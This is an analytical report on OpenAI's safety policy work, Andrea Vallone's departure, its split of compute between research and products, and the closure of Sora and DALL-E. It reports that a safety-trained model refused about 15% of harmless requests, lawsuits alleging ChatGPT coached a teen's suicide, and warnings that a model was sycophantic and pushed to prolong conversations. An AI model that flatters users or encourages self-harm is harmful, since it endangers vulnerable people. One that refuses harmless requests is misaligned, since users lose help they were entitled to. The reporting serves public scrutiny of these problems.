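Suppose a distressed user asks for a method of self-harm. A reply that supplies one gets 4 for helpfulness, and a sympathetic refusal gets 2. The grader then estimates the probability that each reply acknowledges the user's feelings, which the policy weights at +2, and the probability that it contains forbidden content, which the policy weights at -5. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first reply, its total is 4 + 0.2 - 4.5, or -0.3. If they are 0.9 and 0 for the refusal, its total is 2 + 1.8, or 3.8, so the chatbot learns to refuse with sympathy.

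Mu and colleagues compared rule-based rewards with training on people's safety ratings. Researchers judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The model trained on human ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of harmless requests, while the model trained with rule-based rewards gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time and refused about 3% of harmless requests. Rule-based rewards needed only 518 hand-labelled replies.

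That comparison covered only requests that the model should answer or flatly refuse, not the gentler refusals that the policy prescribed for self-harm. In other tests, the models were poor at the style of these gentler refusals until the researchers included more such conversations in training. The method also depends on prior agreement about the right policy, which didn't exist for emotional dependence.

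### The question Vallone worked on

Vallone's work concerned how a model should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or early mental distress. In a LinkedIn post, she called this "a question with almost no established precedents". A request for dangerous information is often recognisable from one message, whereas dependence can develop over weeks of conversation in which every reply is pleasant and harmless. It is also hard to know when to discourage dependence, since a lonely person may benefit from talking to a chatbot for a while.

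OpenAI had an early warning in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times. In September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company announced a 120-day programme of changes that included parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

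OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Vallone's team led the work on the report, which drew on advice from more than 170 clinicians.

| Concern | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor replies, real conversations | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' review | Replies passing automated test, before and after |
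|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Among 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to about 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, 1.2 million who talk explicitly about suicidal plans or intent, and 1.2 million who may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap. The numbers don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because a product with so many users will always have some who are already ill or in crisis.

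OpenAI warned that the estimates could change a lot, because even a low rate of false alarms can inflate a count of rare cases. In a group of a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them, or 630, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms and flag about 1,630 users in total, more than twice the true number.

The improvements also depend on who graded the replies. A reply counted as "poor" if it didn't fully follow OpenAI's own taxonomies, so the results measure how closely replies followed the company's policy, not whether users felt better or relied on ChatGPT less. A 65% fall doesn't show how many poor replies remained. OpenAI published failure rates for its automated tests, but it had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong.

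The clinicians' results are more modest and probably more trustworthy. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer poor ones than GPT-4o, an older model. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% with the August version of GPT-5 to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The two tests used different baselines, so their results aren't directly comparable. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated scores may overstate the improvement. Mu and colleagues had noted a similar risk in their study and added human judges as a check. The clinicians, however, agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

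The report came out while families were suing OpenAI. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. Ortutay (2025) reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* that seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, four of them over deaths by suicide. The lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. In December, another suit was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025).

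### The departure

Vallone told colleagues in October 2025 that she was leaving, and WIRED made the news public in November in *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. She stayed until the end of the year. OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement and that her team would report to Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, in the meantime.

On 15 January 2026 Vallone announced that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026) quotes her as "eager to continue my research" there and to work on fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a language model behaves. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

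Vallone hasn't made Leike's complaint herself. Her public statements describe the work she did and planned to do, and they mention no dispute. She didn't comment to WIRED in November or to the FT in February. Anthropic offered her a job very similar to her old one, and Sam Bowman, a leader of its alignment team, said he was proud of how seriously his colleagues took the question of "how an AI system should behave". She may have accepted the job to continue this research, without any dispute with OpenAI.

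The Irish Times reported that two unnamed people familiar with Vallone's exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. They may have meant that the problem was too hard for anyone, which is plausible when the warning signs are rare and experts disagree about the right reply. Or they may have meant that OpenAI wanted users to be safe but wouldn't accept the changes needed to protect them. The article doesn't make clear which they meant, and only the second would be a complaint about the company's priorities.

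### Attachment as a business problem

There are good reasons to suspect the second. A person who feels understood by ChatGPT is more likely to keep a subscription and return the next day. Encouraging that person to call a friend or take a break may shorten the conversation. A company that judges its product by daily use therefore has a reason to resist limits on attachment, even if nobody there wants to harm anyone.

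Longer conversations aren't always good for OpenAI, though. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for one hour of chat or fifty, and OpenAI pays for the computing the extra hours use. It mainly needs people to keep returning. Advertising gives OpenAI more reason to want longer conversations, because more time in ChatGPT means more chances to show an ad.

The New York Times found evidence of this pressure inside the company. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared the "code orange" in October 2025 and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Vallone gave notice the same month, but these reports don't connect the two events.

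The same investigation described an earlier disagreement about the model OpenAI released that spring. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model praised users too much and pushed too hard to keep conversations going, but others at the company overruled them. This is the critics' best evidence, because it shows commercial and protective aims in conflict over a particular model. However, it involved a different team from Vallone's, and the decision came months before she left.

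OpenAI classed about 0.15% of weekly users as unusually attached to ChatGPT. Its business could withstand losing all of them, since that loss would be far smaller than the growth Turley wanted. But OpenAI can't identify these users perfectly, and a change to the model's personality affects everyone. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users who were in no danger complained that it was cold. The commercial cost of protecting a small group therefore depends mostly on whether the other 99.85% like the changes.

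### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's strongest reply is that it changed the product. It added reminders to take a break during long sessions, trained the model to encourage relationships with real people, and made emotional reliance part of the standard safety tests for future models. Publishing the number of users in distress brought the company bad headlines and may have helped the lawyers suing it. OpenAI probably would not have counted these users if it wanted to ignore the problem.

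These changes came after the first death had led to a lawsuit, so one would also expect them from a company protecting itself. But that weakens the argument about incentives, because lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity make harm to users expensive, and even a company that cares only about money would want to prevent some of it.

OpenAI also kept the team going. Four weeks after Vallone left, it was advertising for a model policy manager at a salary of $255,000 to $325,000, with mental health and teen safety among the team's four main subjects. A later version of the advertisement, OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, was for a specialist in chemical and biological risks. Both were for senior team members rather than a head, so they don't show that OpenAI replaced Vallone, but it is unlikely to have been hiring for work it was giving up.

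Another argument is that this kind of safety research has to be close to the product. Chen's point about learning from real use applies here, and a policy has no effect until someone builds it into training, so an independent team could write excellent rules that nobody used. Vallone's next job gives this argument some support, since she again went to a company with a popular chatbot to shape how its model behaves.

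A team can work closely on a product without having authority over it. The team that worried about ChatGPT's tone worked very closely on the product and still lost the argument. Such a team's ability to protect users depends largely on whether it can delay a release or reject a change that raises daily use. OpenAI hasn't said whether Vallone's team could do either.

### The work in 2026

OpenAI continued the research without Vallone. In May 2026 it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. Users in its internal tests showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them, so at least some protections don't make the chatbot less appealing. But the summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others, and not emotional dependence, which was the other half of Vallone's question.

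In July the company reorganised the safety teams and Heidecke left, one of several safety leaders to go that summer. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that the teams would answer to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Chen said this would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also told employees that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The reorganisation could give safety researchers more influence, but it also makes the same executive responsible for safety and research progress.

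ChatGPT for Teens followed in August, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, but the lawsuits continued. Florida had sued in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The states cited the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to "manipulate users, juice engagement, and build dependency", in the words of Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users were better than those of many competitors, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

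The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that a coordinated group of cases in California had grown to 33 by 1 December. If any reaches trial, the lawyers may obtain internal messages about which protections OpenAI's staff proposed and why managers accepted or rejected them.

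## How much of OpenAI's compute goes to research?

Outsiders can partly check Chen's claim that long-term research took most of OpenAI's compute. They can use investor documents, leaked accounts and outside estimates to roughly calculate how much went to research as a whole in 2024 and 2025, but it is much harder to find out which research got it.

### Who divides the compute

Altman and the head of applications, a post Fidji Simo held in early 2026, decide how to split OpenAI's compute between research and products. Chen and Pachocki then divide the research portion among projects. Chen told Core Memory that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. Researchers apply for credits, and some get compute from flexible pools their managers control.

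Brockman says in Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute has been scarce inside the company for many years. He says every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation".

If Chen and Pachocki spent a full working month, about 160 hours, ranking the 300 projects, they could give each one about half an hour. They presumably spend most of their time on the large ones, so a small exploratory project's ranking would depend on how well a manager describes it. If the spreadsheet lists every project, Chen's "hundreds of bottom-up projects" would mean that researchers proposed most of OpenAI's projects themselves, which would be surprising. Chen may instead have been counting small projects that never reach the spreadsheet.

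An exploratory team could lose chips at either step. Altman and Simo might give more compute to ChatGPT's users and less to research, or Chen and Pachocki might give a larger share of the research compute to language models. Almost all the public figures are about the first step, but the FT's sources complained mostly about the second.

### The estimate for 2024

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 starts from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. According to press reports, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion of research compute, but it was spreading that cost over several years in its accounts, so it actually spent more. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts the spending at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the two to reach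 its estimate of $5 billion.

The two-year spread is a guess, but changing it doesn't affect the result much. Research would be 69% of all compute spending with a one-year spread and 77% with a three-year spread. The documents' age is a bigger weakness, because in September OpenAI could only project its spending for the last quarter. Another report put inference and hosting together at $2.4 billion. If inference cost about $2 billion, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, and about 71% of it went to research.

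Epoch AI estimated the cost of final training runs for the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour), which gives a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for all the models released over about a year is $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research compute. Even the high figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of that spending, so final training runs would account for most of it only if the central estimate were far too low.

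### An even split in 2025

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025. They calculated the cost of inference from the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion and reportedly had a margin of 33%, so inference cost about $8.8 billion. On these figures, research accounted for 49% of compute spending.

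Slightly different figures put research at about half or just over half. Sacra, an investment-research site, puts inference at $8.4 billion, which would make research almost exactly half. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a reported total of $16.3 billion for cloud computing, and the $8.3 billion for research is 51% of that. The likely errors in these numbers are larger than the differences between them, so the split can't be described more precisely than "roughly even", Epoch AI's own description.

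Research's share fell because spending on inference more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, while spending on research compute rose by about two-thirds. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that demand for ChatGPT and for the models OpenAI sells to developers exceeded expectations, and that the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $4 billion of its inference budget on free users, nearly half as much as it spent on research compute.

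Other AI companies devoted a larger share of their compute to research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, so research made up 60%. Stock-market filings by two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, imply shares of about 79% and 95% for parts of the same year. All three companies had far fewer users than ChatGPT. A lab with few users can easily spend most of its compute on research, so OpenAI's lower share partly reflects its popularity and doesn't necessarily mean that its leaders care less about research.

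### The audited accounts

Accounts that leaked later in 2026 provide a check on these estimates. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the journalist Ed Zitron in Where's Your Ed At, drew on audited documents that the FT independently verified. OpenAI spent $12.48 billion in 2024, of which $7.81 billion (63%) went to research and development (R&D). In 2025 it spent about $34 billion, of which $19.18 billion (56%) went to R&D. The R&D figures include salaries, shares awarded to staff and training data as well as chips.

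"Cost of revenue", the line in OpenAI's accounts for the direct cost of serving customers, is probably not a reliable measure of its spending on inference. TechSpot gives it as $7.5 billion for 2025 and links its growth to inference. R&D was more than two and a half times as large. But Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing, which rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in a year. Cost of revenue probably also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's income, reportedly about 20%, or $2.6 billion. That share and the $4.5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on serving paying users add up to $7.1 billion, close to the $7.5 billion in the accounts.

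Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest cloud supplier, are better evidence for Chen's claim. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists $17.2 billion in payments for 2025, including $10.59 billion for R&D. If all of that R&D money bought compute, OpenAI spent at least $2 billion more on research compute than Sevilla and colleagues estimated. Combined with their figure of $8.8 billion for inference, the $10.59 billion would raise research's share to about 55%.

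But those two amounts add up to $19.4 billion, well above the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. Some of the Microsoft money may have paid for other things, or the press figures behind the estimates may have been too low. The accounts make it a little more likely that research got slightly more than half of the compute, but they don't rule out slightly less.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

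OpenAI's compute grew so much in 2025 that research could have received a smaller share and still gained a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1,743,000 a year later, with each unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It based these estimates on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed, assuming that the company's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling and allowing for the power each type of server draws.

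| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research compute | About $5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Spending on inference | About $2 billion | About $8.8 billion |
| Research's share of compute spending | About 71% | About 50% |
| R&D's share of all costs | 63% | 56% |
| Capacity at year-end, in H100-equivalents | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| Implied research capacity, in H100-equivalents | About 276,000 | About 872,000 |

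The last row shows each year's capacity multiplied by research's share of spending, taken as five-sevenths for 2024 and half for 2025. By this calculation, research compute roughly tripled while its share of the total fell by about 21 percentage points.

The calculation is approximate because it applies full-year spending shares to capacity at the end of the year, and assumes that a dollar spent on research buys as much capacity as a dollar spent on inference. If research's share was still falling in December 2025, the true figure was below 872,000. At a 40% share, for example, research would have had about 697,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times the 2024 amount.

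The capacity estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimates from OpenAI's cloud bills, rather than its power supply, are 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. On those figures, research compute grew about 2.3 times. Research compute could have tripled even though spending on it rose by only two-thirds, because a year's spending includes the early months, when OpenAI had far fewer chips, and newer chips do more work for the same money.

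One field's share could therefore fall sharply while its compute barely changed. If a hypothetical field had received 10% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2024 and 3% a year later, its allocation would have gone from about 27,600 H100-equivalents to about 26,200. An executive who said OpenAI had barely cut the field's compute and a researcher in the field who said the company had cut its share by 70% would both be right.

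The researcher would still have reason to complain, because everyone else's research compute would have grown about 3.4 times. A new method would have to compete with language models that were improving through much larger experiments, and a test that looked convincing in 2024 might look small a year later. But the complaint would then be about falling behind colleagues rather than losing chips, and the FT's article doesn't make clear how many of its sources had each complaint.

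On average, research compute was plentiful by the end of 2025. Chen put the core research staff at about 500, so the estimate of 872,000 H100-equivalents works out to roughly 1,700 per person. The actual distribution is uneven, because a few large projects use thousands of chips at a time. Still, if a team couldn't get enough compute for a modest test, it was probably because OpenAI gave the team's work low priority, not because the company lacked chips.

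### Does Chen's "majority" survive?

Chen made his statement at the start of 2026, so he may have been thinking of that year's budget. In the first quarter, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $32 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder, which cited The Information. Brockman testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If "training" in the forecast covers research compute generally, research would get about 64% of that spending. Training gets a similar share in the longer forecast, nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing through 2030.

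These forecasts support Chen's position because they suggest that OpenAI planned to reverse much of the fall in research's share. But OpenAI may not carry out these plans, since it underestimated demand in 2025 and can't easily delay answering customers' queries. Much of the planned money could also go to very large training runs for the next models, which few people would call exploratory.

Every row of the table except the last uses OpenAI's broad definition of long-term research. The table also assumes that final training runs still take a tenth of research compute.

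| Possible meaning of Chen's claim | Share | Is it a majority? |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D, out of all compute in 2025 | 49–55% | Too close to call |
| R&D without final training runs, out of all compute in 2025 | 44–50% | Probably not |
| R&D without final training runs, out of research compute | About 90% | Yes |
| All R&D, out of all costs in 2025 | 56% | Yes |
| R&D without final training runs, out of all compute planned for 2026 | About 58% | Yes, if the forecast holds |
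| Research outside language models, out of research compute | Unknown | Unknown |

Chen spoke of "compute and investment", so the comparison with all costs is fair. But for long-term research to make up more than half of OpenAI's costs in 2025, it would have to account for nearly nine-tenths of the R&D budget, including researchers' pay, which would leave little for short-term work.

Chen's claim is most likely to be true if he meant only research compute, but then an employee worried about ChatGPT taking chips from the lab would learn nothing from it. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute in 2025, the public evidence is too weak to say with confidence that he was right.

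Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total but thinks it might add around 25%. Counting it would reduce research's share in 2025 from about 50% to 40%. Chen could reasonably leave it out, because OpenAI doesn't control those chips and couldn't give them to researchers.

Research compute is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. When a researcher asks Codex to run an experiment, the compute serves research but counts as inference by the usual definition. OpenAI could raise or lower its research share by changing how it classifies this work.

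### Why nobody outside can separate one kind of research from another

None of these figures separates research on language models from other research. The accounts have a single line for R&D. The investor documents had separate amounts for training and research, but the distinction between the two is unclear, and neither amount is broken down by research subject.

Outsiders can estimate training compute only for models that OpenAI releases. Epoch AI can study a released model and estimate how much compute its training used and what that compute cost. The range can be wide, and for Sora Turbo, a version of the video generator, the high estimate is a hundred times the low one. Outsiders can't study failed experiments, or promising ones that stopped because they ran out of chips. Epoch AI therefore estimates research compute outside final training runs by subtracting the cost of released models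 from a reported total.

Even OpenAI might find the division hard to make. GPT-4o works with images and sound as well as text, so its training was partly research on both. A better way of adjusting a model's parameters could improve a language model, a video generator or a robot. Many tests of continual learning, Tworek's subject, would probably have used a language model.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its compute allocation secret. A rival that knew how much compute was going into a new kind of model could guess which ideas were working without having to test them itself. That reason is sensible, but it means Chen is asking the public to trust a figure that only he and a few colleagues can check.

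### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company publicly promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, Leike resigned days later, and OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the amount of compute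 OpenAI had promised.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied to the compute OpenAI had in 2023 and the company was about to acquire far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, a few months after the promise. A fifth of that is about 21,000. OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still been giving alignment research only 1.2% of its capacity by the end of 2025. The word "secured" in the promise may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

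It was also unclear how fast the team could use its allocation. If 20% meant a fifth of those chips at any time for four years, the team could have run large experiments from the start. If it meant a fifth of one year's supply spread over the four years, the team would have had about 5% at a time. Leike could have been short of compute in 2024 while OpenAI said it was still on schedule, and nobody outside the company could check.

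Chen's "majority" is even vaguer than the 2023 promise. That promise specified a percentage, a team and a date, so people could later say that OpenAI had broken it. Chen gave no percentage or period, and "long-term research" has no team whose members could complain about not getting their share. His statement may still be true, but OpenAI's record is a reason to ask for the number behind it.

### What would settle the question

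OpenAI may soon have to publish more. Fortune (2026) reported that it confidentially filed an S-1, the document for a stock-market listing, in June 2026, which lets regulators review the document before investors see it. The Decoder reported that advisers have since recommended waiting until 2027 to list, so a public version may take some time to appear.

MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu hope to extend their analysis when OpenAI lists. A similar disclosure would show whether research had more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and whether the planned recovery in 2026 happened. It probably wouldn't show how much went to work outside language models, because investors have little reason to demand that figure and OpenAI has good reasons to withhold it.

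The spreadsheet Chen and Pachocki use to rank projects would help most, if it records how much compute each one received. OpenAI could publish separate totals for final training runs, other work on language models and everything else in January 2025 and January 2026, without naming any projects. It would need to give chip-hours as well as percentages. If the hours for everything else fell while total research compute was tripling, the FT's sources were right that OpenAI took resources away. If those hours stayed level or rose, the researchers doing that work were worse off only in comparison with their colleagues.

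## What happened to the Sora and DALL-E teams

People familiar with the matter told the FT that the teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, felt "neglected and under-resourced" because OpenAI considered their projects less relevant to ChatGPT, The Irish Times reported. OpenAI's accounts don't show how much compute went to work outside language models. Seven weeks after the report, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and in May it withdrew the DALL-E models from developers. It had newer image models to replace DALL-E but no video model to replace Sora.

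### Why video takes so much compute

DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, makes a still picture from a written description. Sora makes a video clip, and its second version added matching speech and sound effects.

A video generator like Sora starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a clip appears. It treats the clip as many small patches, each covering part of the picture for a moment. It processes all the patches together at every step so that a face or a moving car stays consistent over time.

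If a ten-second clip comes to 50,000 patches and the generator takes 40 steps, it has to process two million patches, while a language model writing a 400-word answer produces about 500 pieces of text. The difference in computation is large, though exactly how large depends on the size of the two models and on how long a reasoning model runs before it answers. Doubling the clip's length more than doubles the computation, because the generator compares the patches with one another.

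According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, each Sora clip took minutes to generate, and OpenAI rationed them. Free users could make about five ten-second clips a day. Subscribers paying $20 a month got a limited number of 15-second clips, and those paying $200 could make clips of up to 25 seconds at a higher resolution.

### Sora's six months as an app

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. OpenAI released the second version on 30 September 2025, along with an app much like TikTok, where people could scroll through an endless feed of clips and put their own likeness, or a friend's, into new ones.

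The Sora app reached a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, and was for a time the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Daily users peaked at around a million soon after the launch, then fell by more than half. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that downloads had dropped 45% by January. MacRumors blames some of the decline on OpenAI's restrictions. After complaints about fake videos of celebrities, the company stopped people from using a celebrity's face or voice without express consent.

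In December 2025, Disney announced a three-year deal to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman's code red memo had asked that same month for a pause on Sora, even though the partnership depended on it.

OpenAI told its employees and the public on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. Disney's staff had met with OpenAI the evening before to work on a Sora project, and learned of the closure 30 minutes after the meeting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces to shut down AI video app Sora* (2026), whose source called it "a big rug-pull". Disney's planned investment was also cancelled, and Axios reported that no money had changed hands. The website and app closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Developers whose software used Sora could keep using it until 24 September.

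### Money, demand and chips

The Sora app was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. It had fewer than half a million daily users, so it was losing more than $2 per user per day, or over $60 a month, three times the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. Attracting more users on the same terms would have increased the loss.

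Yet OpenAI could have afforded Sora's loss of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which was about 4% of what the company probably spent on inference in 2025. Disney's $1 billion would have covered nearly three years of those losses. OpenAI had more trouble finding chips than money. Before announcing the closure, it reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model, code-named Spud, which runs coding and business products. The company told Information Age that it had to put "the highest-value uses" of its compute first.

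OpenAI moved the chips that had been making clips for Sora's users to another product that seemed likely to earn more. Because both uses were products, the move is weak evidence about research at OpenAI.

Weak demand explains the end of the app better than it explains OpenAI's retreat from video. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* noted in October that Google and xAI were still working on video models. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described "a quiet renaissance" in the field that autumn. Much of the new interest comes from companies that sell to filmmakers, who may pay for tools that people making joke clips for friends won't. Disney had planned to use Sora for visual effects and for planning scenes before filming, so OpenAI had at least one such customer.

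The Sora team proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI, faced with the cost of training it, cancelled video generation altogether. This is the best evidence that OpenAI starved video research of resources. It resembles the refusals that the FT's sources described, but their explanation doesn't quite fit, because a video generator inside ChatGPT would have been directly relevant to the chatbot.

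By then Sora's best model ranked 19th on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of video generators, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. A shortage of chips could explain the low rank, but so could the age of Sora's latest major model, which was six months old. The team had received enough compute to build Sora 2 in 2025, so if OpenAI gave it too little, the worst of the shortage probably came afterwards.

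Brockman gave a technical reason for the choice in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He called the Sora models "incredible" but "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models, and said that the two are built very differently and that pursuing both is very hard. An improvement to a language model can help ChatGPT, Codex and the planned automated researcher at once, while many improvements to a video generator help only video. OpenAI would therefore have had to justify a large training run for a successor to Sora almost entirely by its value for video.

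Before the closure, Altman had spoken more warmly about Sora's line of research. He said in an interview with a16z that world models, which learn how a physical scene behaves, would matter more to AGI than people think. His remark makes it hard to argue that OpenAI had always regarded Sora as a distraction, though he could still believe this about world models and close an app for making short clips.

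Together, the losses and the chip shortage are enough to explain why OpenAI closed the app. Brockman's argument is more useful for explaining why it didn't train another video model. The FT's sources were right that video was losing the competition for compute, but "neglected" may be the wrong word for a project that OpenAI's leaders considered and rejected.

### Bill Peebles's farewell

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). In a parting note directly relevant to the dispute over long-term research, he thanked Altman and others for an environment in which his team could pursue ideas away from "the company's mainline roadmap" (quoted in Peters, *OpenAI’s former Sora boss is leaving*).

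Peebles then wrote that it is tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing". Mode collapse is a fault in which an AI model that should produce varied results keeps producing the same few. He argued that "cultivating entropy", by which he presumably meant keeping a variety of ideas alive, is the only way for a research lab to thrive in the long term. He added that Altman "deeply understands this" and that Sora could not have happened at any other company.

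His farewell note reads as a strong endorsement of OpenAI, even though the company had just cancelled his product, and it fits Chen's claim that researchers can start their own projects. But people tend to be generous in farewell notes, and he thanked OpenAI for what it had allowed in the past. His warning against concentrating on the most important thing also sounds somewhat critical of the company, which is now doing that. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science group, left the same day and said the company was spreading the group across its other research teams.

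Peebles is starting a company with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models for filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. By October OpenAI was discussing a deal to take a stake in the new company in return for letting it adapt and sell Sora, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which cites another report in The Information. The two sides hadn't decided whether the start-up would receive the model's parameters. The talks suggest that OpenAI still sees value in Sora but would rather have somebody else pay to develop it.

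### Image generation moved into ChatGPT's models

OpenAI kept working on image generation after the original DALL-E, releasing DALL-E 2 in 2022 and DALL-E 3 in 2023. Both were separate from the language models behind ChatGPT. When someone asked ChatGPT for a picture, it wrote a description and passed that to DALL-E. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT Image 1, which an online note on the history of *DALL-E* calls an "architectural shift". OpenAI's *Is DALL·E 3 available through an API?* describes the new system as based on its "latest multimodal model", meaning one that handles pictures as well as text.

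Image generation had moved to what Brockman called the main branch. OpenAI says the new system is better at following instructions, rendering text and making detailed edits. The change probably also made the work easier to fund, because image researchers could build on a model OpenAI was already training for ChatGPT. Sora's researchers, by contrast, needed a large model of their own.

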